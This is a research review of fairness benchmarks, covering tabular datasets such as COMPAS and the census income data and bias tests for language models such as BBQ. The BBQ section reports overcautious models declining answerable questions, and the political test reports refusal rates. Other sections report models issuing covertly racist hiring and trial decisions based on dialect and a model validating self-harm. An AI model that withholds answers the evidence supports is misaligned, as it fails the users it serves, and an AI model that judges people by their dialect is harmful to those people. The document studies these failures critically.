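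Adult has better origins, since trained interviewers collected the data for the US Census Bureau, but its prediction task is odd. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and no institution decides anything about the person on that basis. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the table from census records and showed that the cut-off is unusually high. The median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right about 89 per cent of the time. An ordinary logistic regression was 85 per cent accurate overall, 91.4 per cent for Black people and 92.7 per cent for women, whereas on most real problems models tend to do worse for historically disadvantaged groups.

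The cut-off also distorts comparisons between algorithms. When Ding and colleagues moved it to around $25,000, closing the gap between groups reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near $50,000. Researchers who relied on Adult had been estimating this loss of accuracy at a cut-off where it happened to be low.

Ding and colleagues released folktables as a replacement for Adult. The software package builds five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, on income, employment, public health insurance, commuting and moving house. The income task has 1.66 million rows for 2018 alone, and researchers can choose the state and the year. Results vary a great deal between states. LFR reduced the racial gap in predicted high incomes by ten percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others, while postprocessing lowered accuracy by less than one point in some and by nearly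 five in others. A model that satisfies demographic parity in one state may violate it in another, so buyers can't assume that a model built elsewhere as "fair" will be fair where they use it.

Folktables covers only the United States, and its income task still uses the $50,000 cut-off so that it can replace Adult, although researchers can choose other cut-offs. Ding and colleagues say they use census data to study algorithms, not to investigate inequality itself.

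Better datasets are of limited use if researchers discard part of the data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers. Of the 59 papers that explained in enough detail how they handled race in the COMPAS data, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged them, and one kept all six categories. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59, so nearly all the published results do not report separately on Asian and Native American defendants. None of the papers examined disability or religion as a protected attribute, and none of the datasets could have been used to examine religion.

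In half of the 262 prediction experiments, the documentation was also too poor for readers to tell with confidence which features the model had used. Simson and colleagues tested how much data preparation matters, using records of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls that nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. They trained the same 13 models on each version and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by equalized odds were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. A published finding that one model is fairer than another on "the Bank dataset" is therefore almost no guide to how the two would compare if someone else had prepared the data.

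### Whether later methods improved on postprocessing

Even a flawed dataset can show which algorithm is better at equalising error rates, as long as every algorithm is tested fairly on the same data. Many researchers assumed that postprocessing was too simple to match more sophisticated methods, and hundreds of papers tried to improve on it. Ding and colleagues had already found reason to doubt that assumption on the national income task. In the table below, the gap is the share of white people whom the model predicts to earn more than $50,000, minus the corresponding share of Black people.

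| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| Preprocessing (LFR) | 78.7% | 16.6 points |
| Postprocessing | 79.2% | 0.3 points |

LFR lowered accuracy by three points and narrowed the gap by about one point. Postprocessing lowered accuracy slightly less and closed almost all of the gap. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat well-chosen thresholds on any of their datasets.

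Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on a much larger scale. Hardt had helped to invent the 2016 method and so had a stake in the result, but the two published their code and detailed results. They paired four ordinary models with two preprocessing and three in-training methods. The models were logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Only 16 of the pairings were possible, so with the four models on their own there were 20 methods. For each of 11 test scenarios, they trained 50 versions of every method with different settings, or 11,000 models in total. The scenarios came from six datasets: the five folktables tasks and a national survey of health-care use.

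Cruz and Hardt identified two flaws in earlier comparisons. A new method often started from a stronger underlying model than the postprocessed model it was competing with. It also usually closed the gap only partly, whereas the standard software for postprocessing closed it completely, at a higher cost in accuracy. To put the methods on equal terms, they defined the violation of equalized odds as follows:

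violation = the largest difference between any two groups in either their true positive rates or their false positive rates

They then wrote software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted level of violation.

They introduced "unprocessing" to correct for unequal starting points. Suppose a new in-training method reaches 78 per cent accuracy with a fairness violation of 5 points. The model produces scores before it gives yes-or-no answers, and unprocessing sets each group's threshold on those scores purely for accuracy, which might yield 80 per cent. Researchers can compare that figure directly with an ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model reaches 81 per cent, its scores are probably better, and setting thresholds on them should give more than 78 per cent accuracy at the same 5-point violation.

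For each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then postprocessed its scores to each level of fairness violation, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on held-out data. In every scenario, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others at every level of violation, within the margin of error.

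Fairness methods sometimes helped. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from combining gradient boosting with a fairness method. Unprocessing showed that these combinations did better because they predicted better, perhaps because some of the fairness methods use far more computing time. Setting thresholds on the resulting scores was enough to reach the best available trade-off. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that thresholds should be enough when a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. Other researchers have since constructed exceptions, but none seems to arise in these tables.

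The study also shows how much the choice of groups affects the measured disparity. The most accurate model on the income task had a violation of 38 points with four racial groups, but 16 points when the data included only white and Black people. Researchers who drop the smaller groups, as most did with COMPAS, can make a disparity look less than half as large before they apply any fairness algorithm.

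Cruz and Hardt tested only tables, not images or text, and only methods with usable public code. They say their work adds nothing on whether anyone should equalise error rates. Thresholds that differ by group also require the decision-maker to know each person's group and act on it openly, which discrimination law may forbid. That is a good practical reason to want another method. But on this evidence, the newer methods that Cruz and Hardt tested did not offer a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which was the usual claim made for such methods.

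### When equally good models disagree

All of these experiments measure the fairness of one trained model at a time. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regressions on random samples of the COMPAS file to see how much predictions depend on which people happen to be in the training data. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant but split evenly on another.

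Their measure of this, self-consistency, is the probability that two models trained in the same way agree about a person. If B models vote, B₀ of them for "no" and B₁ for "yes", then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when the models vote unanimously and about 0.5 when they split evenly. When Cooper and colleagues used random forests on the COMPAS file, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, equivalent to a split of roughly 82 to 18. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the prediction was little better than a coin toss. This happened equally often in both racial groups, so a fairness metric would not detect it. A defendant who stays in jail because of such a prediction has suffered a substantive harm for no good reason, even if defendants of other races run the same risk.

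To make predictions less arbitrary, Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models, took a majority vote, and made no prediction when self-consistency fell below 0.75, which meant that at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. Unexpectedly, the groups' error rates also came out close to equal on every dataset except Adult and one other, although nobody had applied a fairness method. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points.

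The COMPAS result does not refute ProPublica's finding of a much larger gap. Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the COMPAS data and compared white with non-white defendants, whereas ProPublica compared Northpointe's own scores for white and Black defendants. The reported error rates also look better because they leave out the hard cases. With random forests, the simpler version of the method would give no prediction for almost half of the people in the COMPAS test data, and a judge would still have to decide about them. A second version averages the models before the vote and abstains less often, but makes more errors.

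On 2017 New York mortgage applications, the simpler version cut the false negative rate from 10.1 to 3.3 per cent for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4 to 2.2 per cent for everyone else, counting only applicants for whom it made a prediction. Although the rate fell by at least two-thirds in both groups, the gap between them rose from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, so fairness got worse by this metric.

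Cooper and colleagues argue that a fairness gap measured on one model, or on a handful, is weak evidence that the training method produces a gap at all. This undermines many papers that report such a gap and then present an algorithm to close it. Cooper and colleagues do not conclude that machine learning models are fair, and they say that reliable violations of fairness metrics should still concern people.

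### The case for shared benchmarks

Some researchers who know about these faults have a reasonable defence for still using the data. *Beyond Incompatibility*, a 2022 paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, accepts the criticisms of Bao and colleagues but reports results on COMPAS anyway. Its method improves on an earlier one that had been tested on COMPAS, and readers could not otherwise compare the two. The paper presents the results only as a technical comparison and warns that the dataset contains no reliable ground truth. This use of the data seems legitimate because it implies nothing about courts.

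Shared data also made most of the criticism possible. Barenstein could find the cut-off error because ProPublica had published its files. Ding and colleagues could reconstruct Adult because the original census records were available, and Cruz and Hardt then used the resulting tables to check years of claims. If each research group had tested its algorithm on private data, similar mistakes would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

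Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers wrongly treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general abilities. They question the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. The same concern applies to fairness benchmarks. Census data can support the claim that an algorithm halves the violation of equalized odds on the 2018 income task, but not that it reduces discrimination, because the predictions did not affect anyone in the data.

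### Newer benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) have since introduced a much broader collection, FairGround, in *Bias Begins with Data*. Its 44 datasets yield 136 test scenarios when combined with different protected attributes. They ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression five times on each scenario, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many had practically no effect, changing the scores by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

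LFR often ranked well in FairGround but did poorly on the census tasks. One possible reason is that Simson and colleagues compared the methods without unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt found that LFR can produce small gaps, but with a large loss of accuracy, and a ranking by gap alone would still place it high. FairGround therefore doesn't overturn Cruz and Hardt's result, although it shows that a ranking from one or two datasets is unlikely to hold on others. Nearly 60 per cent of its datasets still come from the United States. Simson and colleagues also warn that the collection could encourage a benchmarking culture too focused on "quantitative and superficial notions of fairness".

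Two other recent studies reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether narrowing the gap between groups leaves one of them worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports a large test of eight methods on tabular data, in which one group's gains came with corresponding losses for another. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covers image models and systems that combine images with language. On its seven datasets for single-modality models, a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat the specialised fairness methods. Randomly altering the training data, a common technique not designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several of these datasets.

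Ding and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both results. In image recognition, a picture usually has a right answer, so better models can bring errors close to zero for everyone. A person's income can't be fully predicted from a few columns of census data, and neither can a future arrest from a criminal record. Some errors will remain however good the model is, and a fairness constraint mostly determines who bears them. Many of the decisions that worry critics, including bail and lending, also depend on outcomes that can't be fully predicted.

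More datasets are now available, but Simson and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that studies still commonly rely on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Some researchers now go much further. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) averages its results over 120 tasks and adds 12 more from six benchmarks outside the American Community Survey. But it still presents the familiar chart of accuracy against fairness metrics, and it runs the ordinary models in its comparison at default settings. This is a weaker test than a comparison with the tuned and postprocessed model that no other method could beat in 2023.

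## Bias benchmarks for language models

COMPAS and the census models each predict one recorded outcome, so an analyst can compare their error rates between groups. A language model can write a bedtime story, a job reference or a legal summary, and most such requests have no recorded right answer. Researchers who want to measure its bias therefore write their own test items and decide which answers count as biased.

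### Sentence pairs and their faults

Two early benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs (both 2020), measure which sentences a model rates as likely. StereoSet gives the model a sentence about a member of some group and measures how much probability it assigns to a stereotyped sentence coming next. One CrowS-Pairs item, described in *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a model links alcoholism more readily to people who live in trailer parks than to people who live in mansions. The CrowS-Pairs score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so the ideal is 50 per cent.

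A sentence pair is informative only if it expresses a real stereotype and its two sentences differ in nothing else that matters. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked the tests in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two datasets about pronouns, WinoBias and Winogender. Some tests expressed no recognisable stereotype, some contrasted groups that were not comparable, and others contained mistakes in grammar or logic. The share of tests without such faults ranged from 0 to 58 per cent, depending on the dataset. The datasets also rarely came with a clear definition of stereotyping.

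Faulty items can make a biased model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model favours the stereotype in 70 per cent of the sound pairs, but half of all pairs are faulty and the model splits evenly on those. Its overall score is then 60 per cent, which is closer to the ideal of 50 per cent.

### How BBQ works

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, tests the answers a model gives instead of the probabilities behind them. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote its 325 templates, each based on a stereotype that a research article, news report or other source had described as harmful. They cover nine categories, including age, disability, religion and race, plus two combinations of categories. Filling in different groups and changing their order produces 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Five crowdworkers checked sample questions from each template, and Parrish and colleagues rewrote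 any template on which fewer than four workers chose the intended answer. On a sample of the finished questions, individual workers were right 95.7 per cent of the time.

Each template has an ambiguous version, which lacks the information needed to answer, and a clear version, which supplies it. One template tests the stereotype that girls are bad at maths. These are the correct answers:

| What the model reads | Who is bad at maths? | Who is good at maths? |
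|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Clear: the girl also fears failing, and the boy asks for harder work | The girl | The boy |
| Clear, with the roles swapped | The boy | The girl |

The stereotyped answers are "the girl" to the first question and "the boy" to the second. Asking both questions distinguishes stereotyping from a general tendency to name the girl, because a model that always answers "the girl" gives one stereotyped answer and one that goes against the stereotype.

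For the clear questions, the bias score is

clear score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score is 100 per cent if every such answer fits the stereotype, −100 per cent if every one contradicts it, and zero if they balance. A model that answers every clear question correctly scores zero, because the stereotype fits the facts in exactly half of them. For the ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues apply the same formula to the ambiguous answers and multiply the result by the error rate:

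ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 30 and the opposite answer to 10. Its bias score is 2 × 30/40 − 1, or 0.5, multiplied by the error rate of 0.4, which gives 20 per cent. If the 40 wrong answers had split evenly, the score would have been zero, although the model would still have made 40 unfounded guesses about people.

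A program that printed "unknown" every time, without reading the question, would have an accuracy of 100 per cent on the ambiguous questions and therefore a bias score of zero. Its failure would show only on the clear questions, because it would get all of them wrong.

The models of 2021, by contrast, tended to guess on ambiguous questions. None answered more than 67.5 per cent of them correctly, and between 56 and 77 per cent of their errors matched the stereotype, with the highest shares among the more capable models. When UnifiedQA, the strongest model, was given a text about two students' rooms and asked whose was sloppy, it chose the obese student 80 per cent of the time and never chose the other, although the text gave no reason to choose either. Even on unambiguous questions, models were up to 3.4 percentage points less accurate when the right answer contradicted a stereotype.

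Parrish and colleagues warned developers that a low bias score does not prove their model avoids stereotypes. The benchmark has at most a few dozen templates per category, all short texts about American stereotypes. The total can also be near zero because biases in opposite directions cancel out.

### Scores near the ceiling in 2026

Developers often publish BBQ results in a system card, a document that reports how they tested a model before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares four models:

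| | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |

The best of these models can no longer improve measurably on BBQ's ambiguous questions, but they still can on the clear ones, where the text contains the answer. Opus 5 gets more than one in six of the clear questions wrong, and Sonnet 5 more than one in four. People find these reading questions easy, and the same models solve far harder problems. Anthropic switched off extended reasoning for the test in models that allow this, which may account for some of the errors.

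Excessive caution probably accounts for many of these errors. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's negative bias score to the model being slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. If all its errors are of this kind, an accuracy of 89.9 per cent and a bias score of −0.91 per cent imply that, in 1,000 clear questions split evenly between the two groups, the model wrongly declines to answer about 55 of the 500 whose answers fit a stereotype and 46 of the 500 whose answers contradict one. The difference between the groups is small, but failing to answer 101 answerable questions is poor service. A manager who gives such a model a report and asks which of two employees missed a deadline may be told that nobody can know, even though the report names the person.

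When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it summarised the model's performance on bias and integrity as similar to that of earlier models. That description does not show how often the model fails to use evidence it is given. BBQ's questions have also been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on them, although their errors on clear questions suggest they have not simply memorised the answers.

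Anthropic's other bias test, which covers politics, accounts for caution better. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions, and another Claude model grades whether the two responses are comparable in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Because a model could treat both sides alike by refusing both requests, the card also reports the refusal rate, which fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. But the grader comes from the same family as the models it grades, so it may miss biases that it shares with them.

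### Short tests and realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues examined whether the results of "trick tests" for bias agree with those of tests based on ordinary use. They use the term for questions that researchers design to provoke a biased answer, such as whether an unnamed girl or boy is worse at maths. Users rarely ask a model such questions. The study covered bias about gender and occupation in three versions of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

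One trick test used WinoBias sentences, in which the model must decide whether a gendered pronoun refers to, say, a physician or a secretary. The other gave the model an occupation followed by "is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and short passages for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and Lum and colleagues used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

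They calculated three measures in both settings. Stereotype is the extent to which the results match the usual gender of each occupation. Let m be the share of texts about men in a given occupation and f the share about women. The other two are then

neutrality = average over occupations of |m − f|

skew = average over occupations of (m − f)

The skew and the neutrality measure can give opposite results for the same texts. If a model makes every worker a man in 20 occupations, such as carpenter, and a woman in 20 others, such as nurse, the skew is zero because the two halves cancel out, but the neutrality measure is 1, its worst value.

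Among the three Llama models, the medium-sized one had the least bias on all three trick-test measures. On the realistic tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), while a model picked at random would average three. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar lack of agreement between the trick tests and the realistic tasks. The realistic tasks also agreed poorly with one another, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced language exercises.

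Nine overlapping comparisons among three models cannot rule out a modest relationship. WinoBias was also one of the datasets in which Blodgett and colleagues found faulty items, so a better short test might better predict bias in realistic tasks. But Lum and colleagues cite several earlier studies that likewise found little connection between measurements of a model's internal associations and its bias in applications. On this evidence, a developer who chooses a model by its trick-test score has no good reason to expect less biased stories. Even the realistic tasks measure only bias in the text, not its effects on readers. Lum and colleagues suggest that stereotyped stories might influence which jobs children think are open to them, but they did not study children.

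### Stereotypes that appear only in dialect

BBQ questions usually name the groups being tested, and a model can learn to answer more cautiously when a group is named. Results from 2021 already hinted at this. Two of the larger models relied more on gender stereotypes when a question used first names such as Robert than when it used "man" and "woman".

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, removed the group label. They paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in Standard American English that had the same meaning. They then prompted versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe what a person who says such a thing tends to be like, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives for each version. The method adapts an old technique from linguistics,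 in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects.

When researchers asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable adjectives. When researchers instead used text in African American English without mentioning race, the models produced stereotypes more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans in experiments going back to 1933. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, reduced the overt stereotypes but not the covert ones.

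Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standard American English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second.

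No court decides cases this way, so the percentages are not estimates of harm to defendants. But the experiment shows that a model's score on one kind of bias test can fall while a bias the test cannot detect grows. It also suggests how such a bias could hurt people, since an employer's screening model would receive applicants' own writing, and few applicants state their race. Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. High BBQ scores in 2026 do not show whether newer models have the same bias, because BBQ does not vary dialect.

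### Differences a model should recognise

Most benchmarks count any difference in treatment as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. But the right answer sometimes depends on a person's group. American law, for instance, lets a synagogue restrict its search for a director to Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

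Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Answering correctly requires distinguishing between two groups in half of each set and treating them alike in the other half. Four sets concern facts, such as occupational statistics and American law. The other four depend on value judgements, such as which of two insults is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet.

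The first of their two measures, difference awareness, is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model chooses the right group. The second, contextual awareness, checks that the model does not draw distinctions everywhere:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none was warranted)

If a model makes 600 correct distinctions in the first 1,000 questions and 200 unwarranted ones in the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero.

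In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, which asks for decisions about people who differ only in traits such as race or age. The two models scored between 0.95 and 1 on those benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

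The researchers then added instructions like those developers use to reduce bias, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes. These instructions made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could argue for asylum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instruction made models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups.

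An instruction that improves a conventional bias score can make the model worse for the people the instruction is supposed to protect. The factual questions are the stronger evidence for this, because a false answer about employment statistics or the law is wrong on any view of fairness, and someone who relies on it could lose a legal accommodation. Someone who opposes affirmative action could reasonably reject the expected answers to the questions about it, so a low score on them may reflect a political disagreement. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to select the question sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

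### Decisions about matched applicants

Some researchers now test the decisions that language models make about people, as companies increasingly use models to screen applicants or recommend loans. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. They submitted each profile six times, changing only the name to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Any consistent difference in the decisions must therefore come from the name, although a name can suggest social class as well as race.

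The study covers 7,909 decisions from June and August 2026 by Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B. The models made some decisions directly, and before others they had to reason step by step or imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Each decision was a single response made without tools, so the models did not act as agents in the full sense, despite the benchmark's name.

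In one condition, the model could request one more piece of information before deciding. A lender that demands extra documents from Black applicants burdens them even if it eventually approves the same share of each group, and comparing approval rates would not reveal this. The benchmark measures the disparity as the highest group's request rate minus the lowest group's. In hiring, Haiku requested more information in 10 of 60 decisions about Black women, and in 5 of 60 for each of the three groups with the lowest rate. When Morla and colleagues randomly shuffled the group labels within each profile, gaps at least this large appeared 78 per cent of the time. They found no reliable difference in any of the three fields, though with so few requests they could have missed a modest one.

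The study's main result changed after a correction, which is a reason for caution about bias scores in general. In the first draft, Morla and colleagues took the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile and divided it by the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. However, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is wider on average than the gap between two. For normally distributed noise, the average gaps are 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect. When they compared six scores with six equally noisy ones, the median ratio fell to 0.88.

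A more sensitive test, which looks for a consistent ordering of the groups across profiles, found differences in 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and condition. All four were in hiring, and in each the names suggesting white men received the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of them, Sonnet advanced 50 per cent of the white men and 64.6 per cent of the Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77, just below the four-fifths threshold. But that combination involved only 24 invented profiles, and Black men scored lowest in another combination that narrowly missed statistical significance.

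Other audits summarised by Morla and colleagues reached different results. An and colleagues found disparities across roughly 361,000 résumés with randomised identities, but the disadvantaged group varied. Haim and colleagues found that names associated with Black women drew the least favourable advice across 42 kinds of request. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the tests included realistic detail about the job, so an employer who relied on the simple tests would have adopted a remedy that fails in practice.

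### Catching regressions, and the missing evidence on harm

The best defence of these benchmarks is that they are cheap and repeatable. Morla and colleagues report that theirs costs less than ten dollars per model to run, and Wang and colleagues spent about $150 on access to commercial models for all their experiments. A developer can test every new version and investigate if the result suddenly worsens. This works even when models already score near the maximum. For example, if the next Claude model answered only 80 per cent of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly, Anthropic would know before release that something had gone wrong.

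Benchmarks have also helped researchers develop fixes. Zhao and colleagues created WinoBias in 2018 and used it to show that systems for interpreting pronouns were more accurate on sentences that matched gender stereotypes. They retrained the systems on text with the genders swapped and adjusted the systems' word representations, which removed the gap on WinoBias with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. This repaired a real, specific fault, because a system that misreads "she" when it refers to a physician misunderstands the sentence.

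Looking more directly at what users receive can lead to product changes. Wang and colleagues point to Google's translation service, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that does not specify gender. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's experts read test conversations before launch in which Mythos 5.1 tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, and the company added instructions that partly corrected this in its consumer app. The card describes no comparable change in response to the BBQ results.

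For a bias score to predict harm, it must first predict what a model writes or decides in real use, and that output must then affect somebody. Lum and colleagues tested the first condition and found no reliable connection. Evidence for the second is indirect. Parrish and colleagues chose stereotypes that other sources had linked to harm, but this does not show that reading a model's answer has a harmful effect. Hofmann and colleagues and Morla and colleagues studied decisions with obvious stakes, but the defendants and applicants were imaginary. None of these studies followed people who used a model, or people who were judged with its help, to see whether those exposed to a lower-scoring model fared worse. An employer could run such a study by randomly assigning real applications to recruiters assisted by different models and recording who gets an interview.

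## Publication incentives in fairness research

Some critics think there are so many papers about fairness metrics because these papers are quicker to write and easier to review. Comparing fairness algorithms on the COMPAS dataset takes little more than a computer, while following real job applicants through a hiring process requires a willing employer, legal advice and months of work. The critics also say that leading conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work, favour papers that report a measurable improvement, and that employers then hire people who have published there. They conclude that these incentives lead researchers to neglect slower work on institutions and on the people whom models affect. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

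### Why fairness appealed to so many groups

Narayanan explains the dominance of fairness with little reference to careers. He describes the movement as a coalition of academics, journalists, civil rights groups and others who believed technology should serve justice and not only profit. Each group had its own reasons for expressing that belief as a concern about fairness.

Computer scientists and statisticians could work on a clean mathematical problem without considering the court or company that used the model. Legal scholars gained new questions about established law, such as how rules against discrimination in employment and credit apply to automated decisions. A campaign to reform hiring itself would have given them a less obvious role. Journalists had a story that readers grasped at once, since discrimination provokes people more readily than, for example, the lack of an appeal procedure.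 Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality gained new attention for long-standing problems, partly because bias is easier to measure in a central system than in scattered human decisions.

Fairness also seemed to offer a way around party politics. Americans have argued about redistribution for decades with little progress, but advocates could present a fairer algorithm as a technical matter, or as simply enforcing existing law. Narayanan thinks this was an illusion, because someone still has to decide how strongly to intervene on a group's behalf. He recalls Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Companies found fairness much less threatening than calls for systemic reform. They adopted it under names such as "responsible AI" and reduced it to vague principles they could satisfy with technical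 adjustments.

Narayanan helped to build the field and left it disillusioned, so he knows it well, but he admits that he is generalizing broadly and offers no measurements. His account also weakens the claim that metrics displaced other work. If mathematicians joined because the problem suited their skills, then without fairness metrics many would probably have chosen another mathematical problem instead of studying bail hearings.

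### Whether reviewers and employers reward metrics

The evidence that metric papers are quicker to produce is indirect. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain et al., 2022) classified 224 papers from the first four years of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main venue, which began in 2018. Of these, 75 used ready-made datasets and only 23 used original data. Reusing data saves time, but that does not show that reviewers prefer the resulting papers.

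Laufer and colleagues also surveyed FAccT's authors, reviewers and organisers. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of having reviewers from many disciplines on the quality of peer review. If reviewers struggle with unfamiliar methods, a paper with a standard dataset and a clear numerical result may have an advantage. However, respondents' answers did not seem to depend on their background, so there is no sign that social scientists felt worse treated than engineers. Only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, and three-quarters of them had technical expertise.

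There is better evidence about what successful papers emphasise. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It analysed each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85 and novelty in 77. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any need in society, and only two acknowledged that the work might have negative effects.

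These are mostly general machine learning papers, so they show what fairness researchers compete with when they submit to the same conferences. Someone who wants a fairness paper accepted there has good reason to present it as a measurable improvement. But the sample contains only successful papers. If rejected papers emphasized performance just as often, doing so gave nobody an advantage. The newest papers also predate 2020, when NeurIPS began to require broader impact statements, so more papers probably mention harm now.

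Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which rank language models by benchmark scores or users' votes. All three who worked on natural language processing said reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. One interviewee described reviewers asking why a study had not used larger models, which academic budgets could not cover. The two researchers in human–computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

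This is the most direct evidence that reviewers want high scores, but it comes from three students or postdoctoral researchers and concerns language models in general, not fairness. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one Canadian university and acknowledge that they did not measure effects on publication or funding. Still, if computer scientists in some fields can publish without chasing scores, the pressure depends on what reviewers in each field ask for, and conferences can change that. The interviews also suggest that distrust alone does not end a metric's influence. All eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still treated them as a rough guide, although five had known little or nothing about them beforehand.

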